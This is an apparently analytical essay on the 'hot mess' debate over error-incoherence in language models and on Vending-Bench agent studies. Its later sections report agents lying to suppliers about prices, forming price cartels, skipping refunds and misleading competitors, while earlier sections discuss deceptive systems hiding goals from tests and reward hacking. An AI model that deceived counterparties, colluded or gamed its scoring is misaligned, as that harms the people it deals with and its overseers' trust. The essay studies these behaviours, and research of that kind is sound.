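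Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Their wrong answers were more varied but about as frequent, as in the comparison of models A and B above.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests an explanation unrelated to the model, which is that a short argument may make only one or two of the four options look plausible, while a long one can be used to defend any of them. The comparison within each question can't rule this out. The result still helps predict what happens when models reason at length, but it doesn't show that long reasoning itself disrupts them.

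The trend is a real finding, although it concerns mistakes in general and not specifically goals. A commenter on RobertM's post thinks it is trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and there is no reason for purposeful misbehaviour to increase with them. But bias in this measure includes any mistake the model repeats. If a model consistently gave the same wrong answer to each hard question, error-incoherence would be lower on harder tasks.

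Another post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes that in long runs the model mostly loses track of instructions or warnings it read earlier. It suggests repeating that information just before the point of failure to see whether the failure disappears. The post reports no data, but reminders reduced drift in *Drift No More?*, which is consistent with the idea.

Asking a model to reason longer had a different effect from reasoning that happened to run long. A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives models more room to correct mistakes. They counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" as a possible sign of such corrections, but found no clear pattern.

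### Error-incoherence and the size of the model

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy.

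The difference came mostly from variance. As models grew, bias fell at about the same rate in every group of questions, while variance fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones. As a result, a larger share of the remaining error on the hardest questions varied between attempts. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but error-incoherence did not rise with size in Llama 3 on the hardest MMLU questions.

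RobertM objects that the paper's abstract emphasizes the settings where larger models were more incoherent. He notes that error-incoherence fell as Gemma 3 models got larger in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replies that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings.

Those two settings were the 2023 opinion survey and an experiment with very small networks. Only the third setting used real language models, and its results were mixed, so the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship as "inconsistent". The evidence is enough to reject the idea that size alone makes a model's errors consistent, but not to establish the opposite.

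### Small networks that copied an optimiser

The experiment with small networks is the paper's closest test of pure imitation. The researchers trained the networks only to predict the next token in records of an optimiser at work. The optimiser was a simple program with a clear goal, so the experiment could show whether an imitator learns the goal faster than it learns to pursue it reliably.

The program had to reach the lowest point of a smooth bowl in four dimensions, moving a fixed distance downhill at each step. The bowl curved 50 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its shallowest. The researchers recorded 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps from random starting points and held back a tenth of them for testing. They wrote every position and step as a string of digits and signs, and trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the strings.

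For the final test, each network started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps. After each step, the software added the network's predicted movement to its position and fed the result back in, so earlier errors affected later predictions.

Larger networks followed the program's path for longer and ended closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so most of the remaining error in the largest networks was variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to act reliably over a long sequence.

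But variance is used in an unusual sense here, to describe how widely the endpoints were scattered when the starting points differed. The networks used greedy decoding, so a network would take the same path every time from the same starting point.

Suppose the lowest point is at 0 on a line and two networks each start from four places. The first network ends at 3 every time, while the second ends at −3, 3, −3 and 3. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first network's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Anyone who knows where the second network starts can still predict exactly where it will end.

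The smallest networks eventually lost the path and stopped making progress, which reduced their variance. Getting stuck can therefore make a network look more consistent.

The experiment provides some evidence against Krueger's suggestion that an imitator of a planner will become a competent planner with a slightly wrong aim. As the networks grew, their errors did not increasingly lead to one wrong destination. However, all the recorded paths led to the same lowest point, so there was little doubt about the aim. Krueger's argument is strongest where the records fit two aims equally well, as with the warehouse manager who had never faced a purchase with a slow return. Testing it would require recorded paths that fit two possible destinations, which could be told apart only when the network started somewhere new.

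RobertM makes the related objection that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to pursue something else, so he thinks the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein answers that trends in small models have often continued in large ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. Even if this trend continues, though, it will describe networks that had a clear and constant goal to copy.

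### Averaging many attempts

Hägele and colleagues also tested a way to reduce variance. They collected 320 responses from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 responses. As expected from theory, the variance of these averages fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same.

For model B in the earlier example, averaging 32 answers would cut variance from 0.72 to about 0.02 and error-incoherence from 0.40 to 0.02. But bias² would remain at 1.08, and each wrong option would still have about three times the support of the right one. Averaging helps most when the right answer is the model's most common answer, even if the model often gives a different one.

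Averaging is also hard to use when a model acts in the world, because an agent can't send 32 versions of a payment and average them as it could 32 answers to an exam question. An agent could plan several times before it acts, which would catch some random errors but not those that appear in every plan.

### Two meanings of "incoherent"

Most of the dispute about the paper comes from the word "incoherent". The original paper used it to mean that errors varied between attempts, but in everyday use it describes behaviour that serves no consistent goal. After the criticism, a reply from the paper's team acknowledged that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

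The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | Serves no goal | Serves a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in every attempt | A repetition loop under greedy decoding | An agent that always sends money to the same wrong account |
| Different between attempts | A list of invented titles that changes each time | A fraudster who uses a new trick for each victim |

A loop under greedy decoding has no variance, so all of its error counts as bias, as it would for a model that consistently pursued a wrong goal. GPT-4's tendency to decode "chanted" as "changed" would also count mainly as bias if it happened every time. RobertM's example is a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, which Sohl-Dickstein agrees would count as coherent.

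A system can vary its behavior and still be pursuing a goal. Another commenter on RobertM's post points out that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random. A good rock-paper-scissors player plays each move a third of the time because a predictable player would lose. An experimenter who recorded only the moves would find a lot of variance, even though every move was meant to win.

Whether failures look random or consistent therefore depends on what the experimenter records. If an agent stole from a company in 100 different ways, its methods would vary, but the money could end up in the same place each time. Hägele and colleagues measured outcomes where they could, but these were the options a model chose and the tests it passed, which seldom indicate an action's purpose.

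There is still some reason to expect the two meanings to be connected. A commenter who defends the measure argues that a capable system with a wrong goal would normally know the best way to pursue it and have no reason to vary the result. If it picked a new goal at random each day, it would keep undoing its own work. A high share of variance is therefore some evidence that a system is not competently pursuing one wrong goal. The commenter calls it "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems, which seems about right.

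### Shares and amounts

Error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. Suppose that a larger model reduces bias² from 0.60 to 0.20 and variance from 0.40 to 0.30. Total error halves from 1.00 to 0.50, but error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Bias², the consistent part of the error, is now a third of what it was. If people then give the larger model ten times as much work, the total amount of consistent error more than triples.

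RobertM asks whether he should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, since nearly all its error comes from variance and so counts as incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein thinks that would be a much better position. He argues that when such a model pursued an unintended goal, the goal would vary across copies of the model and over time.

This would make some disasters less likely. A plan that needs many copies of a model to cooperate for months will probably fail if each copy pursues a different goal. But the measure can't distinguish such a model from one that rarely misbehaves and always pursues the same goal when it does. For example, a model that occasionally attacked computers, always for the same purpose, could score as high as model C.

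Errors without a goal can also do great harm. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. Sohl-Dickstein argues in the original post that incoherence would at least be obvious throughout a system's development. That may be true of wildly inconsistent behaviour, but the invented facts that Ivgi and colleagues studied were hard to notice even though they were mostly aimless.

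### Wrong goals that the tests could miss

RobertM complains that the paper mostly assumes away deceptive systems, which behave well until they can pursue a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a system would count as having high bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want. Both can be right. The measure would register the bias if the system acted on its goal during the test, but a system waiting for an opportunity would have little reason to reveal itself in a science quiz. Its ordinary mistakes could even give it a high error-incoherence score.

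The measure also depends on the target the experimenter chooses. In SWE-bench, the target is to pass every automated test, so an agent that passed them all but also added a backdoor to the software would have a recorded error of zero.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers wanted. They don't think the second part was important in their tests. But they worry that when the objective is badly chosen, this part will come to dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

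A pretrained model has no reward to exploit, but its training objective can hide harm in the same way. If the model accurately continued a fraudster's email, its recorded error would be low, no matter how many people the email deceived.

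## When agents break down and when they keep pursuing a goal

An agent reads the result of each action before choosing the next, so if its text degenerates, its actions may degenerate too and affect other people.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has studied how models behave over long runs by having them manage a simulated vending machine. In early 2025, the agents often broke down within a few simulated months. By 2026, the leading models could run the business for a simulated year, and several lied to suppliers or fixed prices with competitors. All of these models had training beyond imitation, so the results are limited evidence about models that only imitate.

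### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determined how much customers bought at each price. A sub-agent, a second AI program that takes written instructions, did the physical jobs, such as stocking the machine.

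Each job was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The model's input included only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could save notes and look them up later. A run ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and the wholesale value of unsold goods. Each model had five runs, and for comparison, one person played the same game for five hours.

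| Manager | Average net worth | Net worth in worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

In its best run, Sonnet tracked its stock of each product and how fast each one sold. It also identified a rise in sales at weekends, which the human player missed. In another run with the same instructions, it sold nothing.

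### How the runs derailed

Every model broke down in some runs, often after the same small mistake. After ordering goods, an agent received an email with the expected delivery date. On that date, the agent would tell its sub-agent to stock the machine in the morning, though the goods might not arrive until later in the day, and the sub-agent would report that the items were missing. Many agents treated this as a crisis, whereas a person would probably have checked again in the afternoon.

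In one run of about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this mistake and also misread the rules. It took ten days without sales to mean that the business had failed. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it had closed the business. When the $2 fee kept appearing on its account, it reported an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. Sonnet answered an automatic message to continue its mission by saying that the business was dead. It later issued a notice that cited the laws of physics as its authority, and eventually sent blank messages.

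Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, although the supplier did deliver the order. Haiku then emailed the supplier every day. It first gave 30 days' notice of legal action, then kept shortening the notice until it was one second. After 77 days, it was demanding $30,926.50: $272.50 as a refund for the goods, $154 for daily fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business.

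The worst run by o3-mini also began with a delivery that had not yet arrived. Later, the model stopped using the format the software needed to carry out its commands. For about 1,300 messages, counting the automatic reminders, it kept writing that it was moving on to the next day without doing so, until the run ended.

A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and gave no useful response for hundreds of messages. It then began writing a story about an agent "listlessly staring into the digital void". In the story, the agent opened its inbox, reread an old email and noticed that the goods had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. Gemini then had the sub-agent restock the machine in the simulation, and made some sales.

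Next-token prediction could explain much of this. A series of furious emails is more likely to continue with another furious email than with a polite question about the delivery date. Similarly, planted errors led to more errors in the sums that Sinha and colleagues tested. Gemini's recovery also fits, because when someone in a story opens an email, its contents usually follow. But Backlund and Petersson did not test this explanation, which they could have done by deleting the angry emails from a model's context and letting the run continue.

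Across nine models, the average day on which the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up was only weakly correlated (0.167) with the average day on which sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory filled up. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a full memory clearly wasn't necessary for a breakdown. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse than those that could see less.

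Pressure from the daily fee doesn't seem to have been the cause either. When the researchers removed the fee for GPT-4o mini, sales did not improve, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting day after day.

### Whether these breakdowns were low-power failures

A low-power failure serves no goal, has little effect, is easy to notice and does not resist correction. The 2025 breakdowns meet some of these conditions better than others.

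The unusable commands from o3-mini served no goal, whereas Haiku's emails were meant to recover money, though the supplier didn't owe any. Recovering money was a reasonable aim, but Haiku had the facts wrong and pursued the aim so badly that it never checked the storeroom again.

The effects inside the game were small. By Sonnet's own count, fees had taken $24 of its $500 by the time it was refusing to continue. But ineffective actions can still be unpleasant or expensive for whoever has to deal with them. Haiku emailed its threats to simulated suppliers. A real supplier would have received one every day for months.

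Anyone who read one of these emails would have known something was wrong, but one reason to use an agent is to avoid checking everything it sends.

It is less clear whether the agents resisted correction. They failed to respond properly to hundreds of reminders, but every reminder was the same automatic sentence, which did not mention the delivery. Nobody told Haiku that the goods were in the storeroom. An operator could have ended any of the runs immediately, and the paper describes no attempt by an agent to prevent this. So the agents kept going in the wrong direction without help, but they may not have been hard to stop.

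Models have also mismanaged real shops, losing small amounts of money. Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the attempt as close to success, with some curious failures. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in a later test at the Wall Street Journal's offices, Claude started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

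### Detecting a meltdown from tool use

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tried to count meltdowns automatically, since vivid transcripts don't show how often they happen. They ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with 23,392 attempts in total. The tasks would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours.

Their test looks at the latest five tool calls and measures how evenly the agent spread them over different tools. If p is the share of calls that went to a particular tool, the measure is

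entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all the tools)

These are the values for three invented sequences, using natural logarithms:

| Latest five tool calls | Entropy |
|---|---|
| email, email, email, email, email | 0 |
| read, write, read, search, write | 1.05 |
| check balance, write notes, send email, restock, check stock | 1.61 |

The software records a meltdown when entropy rises above a threshold and is also sharply higher than it was five calls earlier. The researchers chose the thresholds for both the level and the increase to match a set of hand-labelled attempts.

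The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that these models attempt more ambitious strategies with many steps. If so, breakdowns may not steadily decline as agents improve, because stronger agents take on plans that can go wrong in more ways.

However, the measure doesn't account for the order of the calls. A sensible daily routine for a shop has the highest entropy in the table, and an agent that switched to it from a run of emails could look as if it had melted down. A loop that uses one tool has zero entropy, so the test would probably have missed Haiku's stream of emails. It also couldn't have detected o3-mini's failure, because the model had stopped making tool calls. The 19% figure therefore measures sudden changes in tool use and covers only some of the behaviour that people call a meltdown.

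The same study found that longer tasks lowered scores more in some fields than in others. Agents received credit for each part of a task they completed. In software, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. An extra memory system did not improve long-task results for any of the ten models. This is a little like the result with GPT-4o mini, which ran its vending machine better when it was given less of its history.

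### A year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the business harder to run. Suppliers may overcharge or cheat, deliveries can be late, and customers ask for refunds. A run lasts a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, unless the agent goes bankrupt first. The score is the bank balance at the end. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. Because of these changes, a score from 2026 can't be compared directly with one from 2025.

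Every model in the original test used its tools less as time went on, but the best models in the new test use them at a steady rate all year. In an "arena" version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs or the press |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
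| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes and proposed or joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers but never joined a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Organised a cartel and misled competitors |

These balances, averaged over five or six runs, are far above the $500 that each agent started with. However, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much as GPT-6 Astra made.

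In the arena, Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its competitors, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, Futurism reports, denied it several simulated months later. According to Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings, the model told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had been ordering elsewhere, and the claim helped it get a 40% price cut. Its own year-end review listed unpaid refunds among its successful strategies.

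Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of US competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing products between sellers.

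Some of the lies were quite carefully constructed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices for months. It had used that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price.

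### Misconduct and performance

It would be easy to conclude that agents become more deceptive as they become more capable. The results are less tidy than that.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports finding no examples in Claude Opus 4.8 of the lies or attempts to control competitors that earlier Claude models had shown. The model still took part in price-fixing, though less often. But it was a much worse business manager. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

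Some of these mistakes resemble the failures of much weaker models, and a newer model can still lose track of its work. Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning. With the most reasoning, it used about five times as many tokens, so the software had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot more as a result.

The next model reversed part of the change in conduct. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails concerned coordination. It falsely told one supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. It still made less money than Opus 4.7, which finished with an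 average of $10,937.

Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra did not lie and had the highest score. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. So skill at the task and willingness to cheat can vary separately, and an agent can run this business well without deceiving people.

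These comparisons come mainly from Andon Labs' own accounts of its tests, with a handful of runs per model. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap as large as nine cartels out of 12 against four out of 12 would still occur about one time in ten.

### When an invented price is a lie

A model that quotes a price no supplier offered may only be filling a gap in its knowledge, as with the invented manga titles. Models often misremember prices.

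Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. The false prices from Opus 5.5 clearly meet this test, because its reasoning included a calculation of what to claim. The prices were also all too low, which would save it money, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have been too high.

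These lies are almost the opposite of Haiku's threats under the definition of a low-power failure. They served a goal and achieved it, at least when the supplier lowered its price. They were also hard to notice from outside, because a supplier couldn't see the agent's other emails, and a claim to have paid $1.00 for a soda looks like ordinary bargaining. The lies are little evidence of whether the agents would resist correction, because nobody tried to correct them. Agents could report problems to management, but TechRepublic notes that the only reply was an automatic message saying that someone might or might not act on the report.

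Whether to call them competent failures depends partly on the instructions. Each agent had instructions to maximise its profits and was told that only its bank balance would count. A critic could fairly say that the models were playing a game by its stated rules, and bluffing at poker doesn't make a person dishonest. Some models also recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were only part of it.

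But a real business owner would also ask an agent to make a profit and would not normally want it to commit fraud, so the failure is in how the model pursued the goal rather than in the goal itself. In one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". This weakens the defence that the model regarded the simulation as a game without moral rules. It remains uncertain how often the model would lie to a real supplier, or whether one sentence forbidding false claims would have stopped it.

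A more serious case happened outside a simulation. According to TechRepublic, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out a cyberattack in several stages.

### Keeping to a goal

An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal has to keep pursuing it for long enough to matter. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether agents keep to a goal by giving them an explicit one, then exposing them to pressure towards a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest test, but every model drifted to some extent.

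Drift increased along with the models' tendency to copy patterns as the context grew longer. If an agent spends fifty steps on a competing goal because its instructions temporarily require it, and then continues after the instructions change back, it may only be repeating its recent actions rather than pursuing a newly adopted goal. Blocking those actions would help distinguish the two explanations, and a similar test would help with the spiritual theme in Claude's conversations.

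Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the model that reported a $2 fee to the FBI. The same model can keep pursuing a goal in one setting and break down in another, so a good result on one long task is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

### Why these runs can't settle the question about imitators

None of these agents was a pure imitator, so the change from meltdowns in 2025 to deliberate lies in 2026 may not support the view that better imitators will fail more competently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a chatbot with training beyond next-token prediction, and o3-mini was a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. o3-mini still lost the ability to call its tools despite that training, so a breakdown does not show that a model has learned only to imitate.

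The lies do not show that reinforcement learning was responsible, either. Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave when their training environment rewards it, and then find ways to justify it. This is plausible, but it tested finished models and did not vary their training. A pretrained model might also lie about having a cheaper quote, because human buyers sometimes do and the web contains advice on negotiation. If the context described a ruthless shopkeeper, the lie could be an accurate imitation of one.

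Newer models also differ from older ones in size, training data and many other ways. Even comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 can't show what caused a change in behavior, because Anthropic may have changed several parts of their training at once.

### Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning

A better experiment would have one model run the same business before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools, memory, suppliers and sampling settings. The Olmo 3 base model and its RL-Zero branch would be a natural pair.

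A base model may not follow an instruction to run a shop, so the prompt could instead look like the records of a shop manager, with a few example emails and tool calls. Both versions of the model should receive the same prompt. The examples must be honest, or the base model might lie simply because the manager in the records did.

Counting lies would not be enough, because a model that breaks down in the first week has little chance to deceive a supplier. Training that only made the model more reliable would therefore also increase the number of lies. The following invented results, from 100 runs of each model, show the problem.

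| | Before reinforcement learning | After: same tendency to lie | After: stronger tendency to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the business keeps working | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Working runs with lies to suppliers | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Share of working runs with lies | 25% | 25% | 75% |

In the middle case, four times as many runs contain lies, but a working agent is no more likely to lie than before reinforcement learning. The training made the model competent enough to show a tendency it had already learned from imitation. In the last column, the training also changed that tendency, and only this result would clearly point to reward training as a source of the deception. The calculation is approximate, because the 20 runs in which the base model kept working may have been unusually easy.

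The experimenter would also need a version of the model given the same amount of extra training by next-token prediction. Otherwise, any change could come from more training in general. Comparing different rewards would also help. If lying rose only when the reward was profit, the training probably taught the model that lying increases profit. If it also rose after training on mathematics problems, where lying to a supplier is never rewarded, then perhaps a general habit of pursuing results had carried over into business.

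Finally, some of the suppliers should check the agent's claims with one another. When a supplier catches the false quote, a model imitating a typical negotiation may repeat it or give up, whereas a model working towards a lower price should try something else. That would be a greater concern if the model had not been instructed to maximise profit.

The main practical obstacle is that a small base model might be too weak, breaking down in nearly every run and leaving too few working runs to compare. The developers of the largest models could run the experiment on their stronger base models.
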